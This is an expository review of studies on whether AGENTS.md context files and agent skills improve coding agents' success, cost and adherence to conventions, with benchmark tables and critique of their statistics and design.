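An agent using MemGovern has to search for a card and decide whether to open it. Developers can also give agents instructions in a file that the harness loads automatically. This file is usually named `AGENTS.md`, or `CLAUDE.md` for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. More than 60,000 open-source projects use `AGENTS.md`, according to the format's official site. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), a study of these files, cites a census that found instructions for agents in 26.3% of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories.

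### What the files contain

The file is ordinary text with no required sections. It holds details that an agent needs but that would clutter a README, which introduces the project to people. The short example on the official site lists commands for installing the project and running its tests, followed by style rules such as single quotes and no semicolons. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier study of about 2,300 such files, in which 70% covered implementation details, 68% architecture, 62% build and run commands, and only 14.5% security.

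Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, works through an imagined project with a web application, a Python service and a "generated client", meaning code that a program writes from a description of the service. Kearns works for the Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the format. With the file Kearns proposes, an agent that has to add a field to the service would get a plan like this:

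1. Add the field to the description in `schemas/openapi.yaml`.
2. Run `pnpm generate:client` to rebuild the client.
3. Change the service's own code, running the affected test along the way.
4. Run all of the service's tests and the style checker before finishing.

Without the file, a capable agent would probably still do steps 3 and 4, but it might edit the generated client by hand, and the next rebuild would erase those edits.

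### How the text enters every session

OpenAI's Codex reads these files before it does anything else. *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex takes at most one file from each folder between the project's root and the current folder and joins them in that order, up to a default limit of 32 KiB. Claude Code loads files in a similar way at the start of a session, but it loads those in subfolders only when the agent opens something there. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, describes the same delayed loading in Mistral Vibe and OpenCode. Another of the eleven, Hermes, scans each file for planted instructions and rejects the whole file if it finds a match.

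Anthropic advises keeping a `CLAUDE.md` under 200 lines, because a longer file takes up more of the model's input and Claude follows it less consistently. Procedures for one kind of job belong in separate files, called skills, that load only when needed.

In the formula from the Birdtray example, a standing file raises the chance of finding the right text to 1 for anything the file contains. For example, the BeyondSWE agent that looked up the wrong version of Django would have seen the right version number from the start if a standing file had included it.

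An instruction in AGENTS.md does harm when an agent follows it on a task it doesn't suit. Osmani, in *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md*, gives the example of a rule to run the full test suite before committing. An agent that has changed only documentation still runs the whole suite, which takes time and money and finds nothing.

### A benchmark of projects that already had such files

*Evaluating AGENTS.md*, by Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, tested whether the files help agents solve more tasks. The researchers first published their results in February 2026, and later revised the numbers and renamed their benchmark CTXBENCH.

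SWE-bench was little use for testing files written by developers, because no project in the version the researchers used had a context file (their general term for `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`). They looked instead for Python projects with a context file, a test suite and at least 400 pull requests. They drew 138 tasks, across 12 lesser-known projects, from 5,694 pull requests. Many of the original changes came without tests, so Codex wrote new tests and task descriptions. The researchers reviewed them all by hand and loosened the tests for 25 tasks because they required needless details, such as the exact wording of an error message.

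Four agents attempted each task once with no context file, once with a file written by a model and once with the developers' file. The researchers generated the model-written file with the command that each agent's maker recommends. They also ran the first two conditions on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 SWE-bench tasks.

| Agent on CTXBENCH | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
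| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The next table gives the average differences. The cost is what the model's provider charges per task.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Difference (points) | p-value | Change in cost |
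|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written file against none | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 | 0.87 | +20% |
| Model-written file against none | CTXBENCH | −2 | 0.37 | +23% |
| Developers' file against none | CTXBENCH | +2.4 | 0.21 | +19% |
| Developers' file against model-written | CTXBENCH | +4.2 | 0.038 | – |

Neither kind of file made a significant difference to the success rate compared with having no file. If developers' files had no effect, a gap of 2.4 points or more would still turn up about one time in five. The cost increases were all significant.

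Gloaguen and colleagues write that developers' files beat model-written ones by "7% on average", which looks inconsistent with the 4.2 points in the table. Both are correct, because 4.2 is about 7% of 57.8. (The 7% could also be left over from the first version, for which InfoQ's *New Research Reassesses the Value of AGENTS.md Files for AI Coding* reported a gain of 4% for developers' files and a loss of 3% for model-written ones, which are 7 apart.)

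This is the only significant comparison of the four, and it is weaker than it looks because a common correction for making four comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125. The averages also depend on individual agents. With developers' files, the four agents together solved 13 more tasks than without them, but Qwen Code, the weakest agent, accounts for 11 of those. With model-written files, Claude Code solved 11 fewer tasks, while the other three together solved one more.

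The detailed task descriptions may have left the context files with less to add. When Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the SWE-bench descriptions in the same style, GPT-5.2's success rate without a context file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%. Adding a model-written file then lowered the rate by 4 points, compared with 2 points under the original descriptions. A user who types one vague sentence might benefit more from a context file, but the 2-point difference is too small to show this.

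### Why following the instructions didn't solve more tasks

The commands the agents ran indicate that they used the files, so ignoring them is unlikely to explain the result. Agents ran uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of that gap must come from projects that have no use for uv and so never mention it. But on the same tasks, agents also used project-specific tools more often with a file than without one.

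With context files, the agents ran more tests, searched more and read more files. Files written by developers added an average of 3.3 steps per task and increased GPT-5.2's use of reasoning tokens by 20%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that this kind of evidence shows only that the agent received the instructions, and that the benefit has to be measured in completed tasks or lower costs. An extra step turns a failure into a success only if skipping it caused the failure. For example, running a project's existing tests can reveal that a change has broken existing behavior, but usually not that the new feature is wrong.

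An experiment with GPT-5.2 supports this account. Gloaguen and colleagues removed the section about testing from the model-written files and ran the tasks again. The cost per task fell from $0.47 to $0.37 on CTXBENCH and from $0.33 to $0.28 on SWE-bench Lite, both significant reductions. The success rate fell by 1.5 points on CTXBENCH and rose by 3.4 on SWE-bench Lite, and neither change was significant. So the testing instructions made the agent do extra work, which raised the cost without measurably improving the success rate.

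Overviews of the code showed even less benefit. Eight of the 12 files written by developers include one, as do nearly all the files written by three of the four models. Gloaguen and colleagues found no meaningful reduction in the number of steps agents took before first touching a file that the real fix had changed, which is where an overview should help. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps because it searched for the context file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already put the text in its input.

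Gloaguen and colleagues suggested in the abstract of the February version that unnecessary requirements can make a task harder. The revised results give less support for this, since the drop in success could easily be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that unnecessary requirements make a task more expensive.

### Removing all the other documentation

The files may also fail to help because they repeat what the agent can find in the project anyway. To test this, Gloaguen and colleagues had the models write their context files as usual, then deleted every other Markdown file, the example code and the contents of the `docs` folder, leaving the context file as the only documentation. Model-written files then raised the success rate by an average of 2.7 points and did better than the developers' files.

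This gain can't be compared directly with the 2-point loss in the main results, because Claude Code accounted for all of that loss and the researchers left it out of this test to save money. For the other three agents, model-written files were worth about 0.2 points with the documentation in place, so removing the documentation increased their value by about 2.5 points. With 414 runs in each condition, the standard error of a difference between two independent samples is about 3.5 points, so this increase only hints that model-written files are redundant with the documentation.

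The developers' files had added about 4 points to the same three agents' scores in the main test, so it is odd that they fell behind here. This may be because the models wrote their files while the documentation still existed, so each file summarized what the researchers then deleted. Developers tend to write files to accompany the documentation. The file for the code editor VS Code, for example, mostly refers agents to other instructions in the project, and a file like that loses most of its value if those instructions are removed.

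So a model-written file might be worth having for a project with hardly any documentation. Gloaguen and colleagues think this could explain why some developers see an improvement after adding one.

### The July 2026 ablation

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) used newer models and also varied how the agent received the text. The 17 tasks came from three Python projects. Khatri removed the `AGENTS.md` from each project, then gave the agent no guidance, the full text on every turn, or a set of files organised by topic to read when needed. Each task had three runs per condition, for 288 scored runs in total.

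| Agent | No guidance | Full text every turn | Files to read when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 (15 tasks) | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 (17 tasks) | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

None of the differences is significant, but the experiment could only have detected a very large effect. Khatri calculates that it would have missed a true difference of 30 points 43% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. The results are therefore compatible with both the 2.4-point gain on CTXBENCH and a loss of the same size. The two studies are also not completely independent, because both benchmarks include the compiler opshin. For two of the projects, the topic files were 10 and 18 times as long as the original `AGENTS.md`, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of reading on demand.

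Khatri examined the failures and found that in attempts that failed only a few tests, the agent usually had the facts it needed. One task in firebase-admin-python, a Google software kit, was to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a request to fail and then tried again. In an opshin task, the agent had learned the relevant rule from the code but connected the check incorrectly. A file of general project guidance wouldn't have prevented either mistake.

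Khatri then reran these two tasks under all three conditions, and the guidance never turned a consistent failure into a success. Claude Code solved the login task in two of three runs without guidance, one with the full text and none with the topic files. Three runs are too few to conclude that the guidance did harm.

### Faster in one study, more expensive in another

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured time and token use instead of success. They had Codex, running on GPT-5.2-Codex, recreate 124 merged pull requests from ten projects, with and without the developers' `AGENTS.md`.

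| Median per task | Without file | With file | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | 98.6 seconds | 70.3 seconds | −28.64% |
| Output tokens | 2,925 | 2,440 | −16.58% |
| Total tokens | 223,707 | 226,582 | +1.29% |

The reductions in runtime and output are significant, but the change in total tokens is not. This partly explains how a file can save time in one study and raise costs in another. A model generates its output piece by piece, so it usually finishes sooner when it writes less. But providers also charge for input, and output made up less than 2% of the tokens in these runs. A file could therefore shorten a run considerably without reducing its cost by much.

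The different measures can't fully explain why the studies disagree, because GPT-5.2 did more reasoning with developers' files on CTXBENCH, and reasoning counts as output. Gloaguen and colleagues tested both Codex and Claude, and their largest increase in cost came from Codex. With developers' files, GPT-5.2's cost per task rose from $0.38 to $0.54. These results count against Khatri's suggestion that the studies disagree because one used Codex and the other used Claude.

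The tasks and context files are a more likely cause. Lulla and colleagues chose changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files, while the average change in CTXBENCH is 119 lines and the largest is 1,973. They also kept only context files that describe the project, its structure and its conventions. They think these descriptions reduce how much the agent has to explore, but they didn't analyse the agents' commands to check, and the CTXBENCH records show no such reduction.

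They also didn't grade the results or run tests, though they compared 50 of the changes with the originals and found them to be real attempts at the task. Some of the faster runs could have been faster because the agent checked less.

The effect on time can also depend on a single line in the file. The `AGENTS.md` for opshin includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. In Khatri's experiment, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. The difference comes from only five tasks and could be due to chance, but the mechanism makes sense. On firebase-admin-python, where the tests are quick, attempts took 82 seconds longer with guidance. A rule like the one in Osmani's example would add more time. An average over many projects combines files that reduce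 the agent's work with files that add to it, so two studies with different projects can easily get opposite results.

Single runs add more noise. The Agentic AI Foundation tested a twelve-line `AGENTS.md` on one project, first with one run per condition and then with five. The first comparison turned out to be misleading. Over the longer test, the agent spent time reorienting itself or ran an unrequested production build in two of the five runs without the file and in none of the five with it.

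### Conventions that the tests don't check

Defenders of context files reply that these studies measure the wrong thing. One developer quoted by InfoQ argued that the files are mainly for knowledge that a model can't infer from the project. Such knowledge is common in companies' private code and rare in the small public projects that researchers can study, according to the developer. One public example is the `AGENTS.md` in Kubo, a file-sharing program written in Go. It includes an instruction to build with `make build` because the usual `go build` leaves out settings that the program needs. The file for Gutenberg, the WordPress editor, lists which layers of the code may depend on which others. A change can break such a rule and still pass every test, so a benchmark that only counts passed tests doesn't measure whether the file prevents these violations.

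Zhu, Xu and colleagues provide the best evidence for this reply in *Precedent or Intent?* (2026). They asked two agents to add a feature to four open-source web services in which all the closely related code returned data in a plain format. The hidden tests accepted that format or one that wraps the data under the label `data`. Without further instructions, none of the 120 runs used the wrapper. When a rule in `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` required it, 117 of 120 runs used it and passed the tests. Test scores alone would not have shown this change, because either format could pass.

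In the same study, agents working in a small project built for the experiment followed the convention used throughout the existing code in 359 of 360 runs, even when they usually preferred a different one. A written rule in AGENTS.md adds little in that situation. It is much more useful when the convention is new or when the only examples are in another part of the project. Agents adopted a convention 96% of the time when three files for the feature they were extending followed it, but 4% of the time when the three files belonged to a neighbouring feature.

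A written rule that included a statement of its priority overrode the existing code in 59 of 60 runs, while a code example alone did so in 38. Examples had been the most useful kind of text in NovelAPIBench, probably because the model there had to learn how to call a function, while here it had to choose which of two familiar forms the developers wanted.

However, a single clear rule is an easy test. Voria and colleagues extracted an average of 24 instructions from each of 621 real context files and were able to check 2,053 of them against code that agents had committed. Average compliance was 59.8%, but the median was 100%, because agents followed many instructions every time and others never. These figures are rough because about three in ten of the checking programs didn't match the instruction properly. The method also can't check instructions such as "run the linter", which leave no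 trace in the code.

Gloaguen and colleagues partly agree with the defenders. They recommend leaving out model-written files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements that aren't already in the README, such as unusual conventions. Even then, the agent may ignore the file. Anthropic describes `CLAUDE.md` as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends a hook, a program the harness runs before an action, for anything the agent must never do. Kearns similarly recommends automatic checks for formatting and forbidden dependencies, since they work whether or not the agent follows the file.

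## SkillsBench: written procedures from people and from models

According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), a skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and other resources. Unlike `AGENTS.md`, it loads only when a task requires it. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* gives the example of a folder for the company's branding, which contains a main file called `SKILL.md`, separate files on documents and slide decks, and a script that applies a template.

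At first the agent sees only each skill's name and description. If one seems to fit the task, the agent loads the full `SKILL.md` and then opens the other files as needed. An unused skill takes up almost none of the agent's context, but the agent has to recognise the right skill from a line or two of text. That can be hard because there are so many. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million published skills.

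### One task as steps and checks

One SkillsBench task is to take a 3D scene made with the web library Three.js and save its parts as separate files. The scene consists of shapes, called meshes, in named groups, and a group can contain other groups. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, print a skill for this job that a model wrote. In outline, it divides the work like this:

1. Read the request and inspect every input file before changing anything.
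2. Run the export script in the skill's folder. If the script can't read the scene's format, write another exporter that follows the same rules.
3. Assign each mesh to the nearest named group above it, and to no other group.
4. Convert each mesh to its position in the whole scene before saving it.
5. Save one file for each mesh and a combined file for each group.
6. Check that every expected folder and file exists, that each file contains a shape, and that the combined files have the right meshes in the right places.

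Steps 3 and 4 prevent an easily overlooked mistake. In a practice run without them, all 60 single-mesh files were correct, but a combined file was wrong because the agent had chosen the wrong meshes and measured their positions relative to the group. The agent failed all five test runs with only general advice and passed all five with the finished skill.

### Three conditions, 87 tasks

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance, cybersecurity and software engineering. Li and colleagues estimate that 81 of them would take a human specialist at least an hour. Each task runs in a container with its own data, and a fixed test script, rather than a language model, grades the result as pass or fail. Li and colleagues confirmed that a reference solution passes each test.

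Three agents attempted every task under three conditions: with no skills, with the curated skills that come with the task, and with only skills they had just written for themselves using Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill for writing skills. The request never named a skill to use.

| Agent | No skills | Curated skills | Self-generated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% (+18.2) | 34.9% (−8.1) |
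| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% (+19.7) | 35.5% (−11.3) |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% (+24.8) | 24.5% (−11.5) |

For two independent samples of 87 tasks, the standard error of a difference is at most about 7.5 points. The curated gains are well beyond that. Each loss from self-generated skills could be due to chance, though it is telling that all three agents did worse. Li and colleagues also ran 15 other combinations of model and harness with and without curated skills, and all of them improved. The average over the 18 was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. (The first version of the paper, from February 2026, reported a gain of 16.2 points for curated skills and a loss of 1.3 for self-generated ones.)

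Li and colleagues found three problems in the runs with self-generated skills. Sometimes the agent never opened the skill it had written, sometimes writing the skill took effort away from the task, and sometimes the skill contained errors stated confidently. Only the errors concern the quality of the procedure, so the result is weak evidence that models write bad procedures.

Curated skills can also hinder agents, and 13 of the 87 tasks had lower average scores with them. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, examined one of these closely, an exam-scheduling task. The task allows any method, but its skills favour integer programming, which searches for the best possible timetable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed all three runs without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills.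 In one of those runs its solver was also cut off, but it switched to a simpler method and kept a workable timetable.

### Giving several skills an order

Tasks with one to three curated skills gained 18 to 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1. These are different tasks, so the number of skills may not be the cause. But an agent with several skills has to work out how they fit together, and Cheng and colleagues tested whether a plan helps. For the 41 tasks with at least three skills, they kept the skills the same and added increasingly detailed handwritten plans.

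| Guidance | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 44.7% | 35.0% | 11.4% |
| Skills without a plan | 52.0% | 39.8% | 21.1% |
| Skills and the order to use them in | 52.9% | 48.0% | 22.0% |
| Skills in stages, each with a goal | 55.3% | 51.2% | 25.2% |
| Skills with the files that each step must pass on | 58.5% | 51.2% | 27.6% |

One task is to read dates and totals from photographed receipts and put them in a spreadsheet. The most detailed plan requires the agent to save the raw text from each image, then the extracted dates and totals, before building the spreadsheet. In one run, GPT-5.5 used the saved text to correct the extracted figures and then rebuilt the spreadsheet. The model passed all three runs with this plan and none with any other.

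Goals and intermediate files both give the agent something to check, which the order of the steps alone doesn't. All three models did better with goals than with only the order. This pattern is clearer than in the Google Slides experiment, where grouping the steps made little difference. The evidence for intermediate files is weaker. GPT-5.5 passed four more of its 123 runs with them than with goals, and three of those four extra passes were on the receipts task.

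### Skills that fit the test too well

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, object that the curated skills are too closely matched to the tasks. For example, a task about finding flood days at US river stations comes with three skills that together amount to a plan for the whole job. One explains how to download the water levels, another gives the exact web address of the official flood thresholds, and the third has code for counting flood days.

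Li and colleagues required contributors to write skills for a class of problems, independently of the benchmark, and an automatic check rejected any skill containing the task's filenames, special numbers or expected outputs. But the flood skills could pass such a check and still leave the agent with little to work out.

Li and colleagues' task selection also favours skills, because they rejected candidate tasks on which the conditions showed no measurable difference. That is reasonable for a benchmark meant to compare skills, but it removes many of the cases where a skill would have made no difference. The average gain is therefore probably larger than a user should expect from a relevant skill on a new job.

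In April 2026, Liu and colleagues measured how much of the gain remains in more ordinary conditions. They collected 34,198 public skills and ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 84 SkillsBench tasks in stages, with the right skills harder to get each time.

| What the agent had | Tasks passed | Gain over no skills (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | +20.0 |
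| Curated skills, to load or ignore | 51.2% | +15.8 |
| Curated skills mixed with distractors | 43.5% | +8.1 |
| A search of the collection, curated skills included | 40.1% | +4.7 |
| A search of the collection, curated skills removed | 38.4% | +3.0 |
| No skills | 35.4% | – |

Adding distractors caused the largest single drop, although it brought the total to only five skills. Claude loaded all the curated skills in 49% of runs when only those were available, and in 31% when distractors were present too. Names and descriptions were evidently not enough for it to tell which skills it needed.

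The formula from the Birdtray example roughly accounts for the next drop. Claude's best search method put 65.5% of the curated skills among its top five results. Curated skills were worth 8.1 points when the agent had to pick them out of five, so finding about two-thirds of them should be worth:

0.655 × 8.1 = 5.3 points

The actual gain was 4.7. With only 84 tasks, the match could be luck, but it suggests that better search would recover less than half of what the agent lost between the first row and the fourth. Most of the loss came from skills that the agent had but didn't load or use well.

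With only non-curated skills available, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 scored one or two points lower than with no skills. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models, but the differences are too small to show that. Neither model benefited noticeably from these skills.

Public skills did somewhat better in Cheng and colleagues' study, where a separate model picked the skill and the agent was explicitly asked to use it. On 23 tasks with a single curated skill, that skill added an average of 10 points across three models, and the top-ranked public alternative added about 5. Some of the shortfall comes from skills that match a task's topic but don't help with the hard part. For example, in a task on cleaning up laboratory results, the agent's main difficulty was working out which unit each value was in, but the top-ranked skill converts medical units only if the user supplies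 the original unit.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a fairer test of unfamiliar work because nobody prepared skills for its 89 command-line tasks. Skills from the public collection raised Claude's score from 57.7% to 61.4% and Kimi's from 46.6% to 50.6%, while Qwen's fell from 44.7% to 44.2%. A gain of about 4 points for the better models is plausible, but each of these changes could be due to chance.

### Public skills on real repositories

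*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills for software engineering. Each skill was paired with a real GitHub repository, and a model wrote ten requirements that the skill should help with and automatic checks for each. Four combinations of model and harness attempted every requirement once with the skill and once without, for 3,920 pairs of runs.

On average, agents passed 76.6% of the checks without a skill and 76.9% with one. The setup should have favoured the skills, because each requirement came from the skill's own content and the harness loaded the full text at the start, so the agent didn't have to search for a skill or choose one. But the agents had limited room to improve, since both runs passed every check in a third of the pairs. The requirements also list the files to change and the conditions to meet, so a skill may have less to add. Software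 engineering was also one of the weaker fields for skills in SkillsBench, with a gain of 11.6 points compared with 28.8 in natural science.

Han and colleagues found no significant effect for 92 of the 98 skills, and labeled four helpful and two harmful. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of 98 skills with no effect would be labeled helpful or harmful by chance, so the count of six is no evidence that any of them has an effect. Two of the six are more convincing because they had large effects in the same direction in all four combinations.

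One of these is a skill for Viper, a library that reads a program's settings. The skill raised the share of checks passed from 59.6% to 77.3%. Agents were expected to use Viper, and they did so in all 40 runs with the skill, but in half of the runs without it they wrote their own, more fragile code. The other skill, on asynchronous programming in Python, lowered the share from 83.2% to 66.2%.

A skill for GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, shows that relevant text can make an agent perform worse. One requirement of the task was to add four workflow files under the folder `ci/`. Without the skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 put them there and passed all 16 checks. The skill contains a template for almost exactly this kind of file, with GitHub's usual folder on its first line. With the skill, Haiku copied that location too and failed 14 of the 16 checks. The template was correct for a slightly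 different task, as were the search results for the wrong version of Django.

### Do people have to write the procedure?

Models wrote the self-generated skills in SkillsBench without first trying the task. Skill∞, a system by Tao and colleagues, lets a model practise. It starts with a skill that contains only general advice. An agent tries the skill on a training version of the task, then reads the record of the run, the tests and the reference solution. The agent then revises the skill and states what result would prove the revision wrong. The system scores each revision on validation tasks, and a second agent reviews it without seeing the first agent's reasoning. Each skill can be revised up to four times.

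The instructions for this process are also a skill, and the system had already improved them in the same way. Tao and colleagues published the results in October 2026. They ran GPT-6 Luna in Codex five times on each of 83 SkillsBench tasks.

| Skill | Runs passed |
|---|---|
| Skill∞ | 60.7% |
| Human-curated | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ with its original improvement instructions | 55.9% |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier system that also practises | 54.5% |
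| None | 45.5% |
| Self-generated, without practice | 42.9% |

The same model wrote the skills that scored 60.7% and those that scored 42.9%, so a procedure can help even if a person didn't write it. But the model seems to need feedback from trying the procedure.

Skill∞'s lead over human-curated skills is less secure. It amounts to 3.6 tasks out of 83, and the five mathematics tasks account for 2.6 of them. Human-curated skills did better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. Skill∞ also led by 5.3 points with GPT-5.6 Luna and by 3.6 in another harness, OpenCode, but both results come from the same 83 tasks. SkillEvolver had scored 56.9% with Claude Opus 4.6, against 43.6% for human-curated skills, but it fell slightly behind them with GPT-6 Luna.

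The tuning and test tasks were separate but closely related. In *SkillEvolver*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) generated the tuning tasks from the SkillsBench tasks. They changed the data and filenames, and sometimes the subject, but kept the same form of test and shape of output. A model that reads the tests and solution for a tuning task therefore learns a lot about the corresponding test task.

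The 3D scene skill's two most important rules, on grouping and position, match what the agent found in the program that generates the training task's correct answers. Its sample command also includes specific file paths, a kind of detail that SkillsBench's leakage check is meant to keep out of human-written skills. The scene task was also one of those used to refine the improvement instructions, so those instructions were not developed entirely independently of the test.

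The comparison therefore favours the model, which could tune its skills on a task closely related to each test, while the human authors were supposed to write for a general class of problems. People also contributed to the model's result, because they designed the tasks from which the training tasks were derived. The method suits recurring jobs with a reliable test. Someone installing an unfamiliar program once has no reference solution to learn from and little reason to pay for the practice, which used an average of 8.7 million input tokens per skill.

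When the training version differs more from the real task, practice can make an agent worse. Zhang and colleagues describe a SkillsBench task in which the agent fills in a California small-claims form. SkillEvolver practised on a medical intake form and produced a rule to leave a field empty unless the description mentions it. The rule is right for the medical form, but the court form has boxes that the applicant must tick "no" when the description doesn't mention the topic. The agent passed all four runs without a skill and none of the five with SkillEvolver's skill. A second round of practice on the medical form only reinforced the rule.
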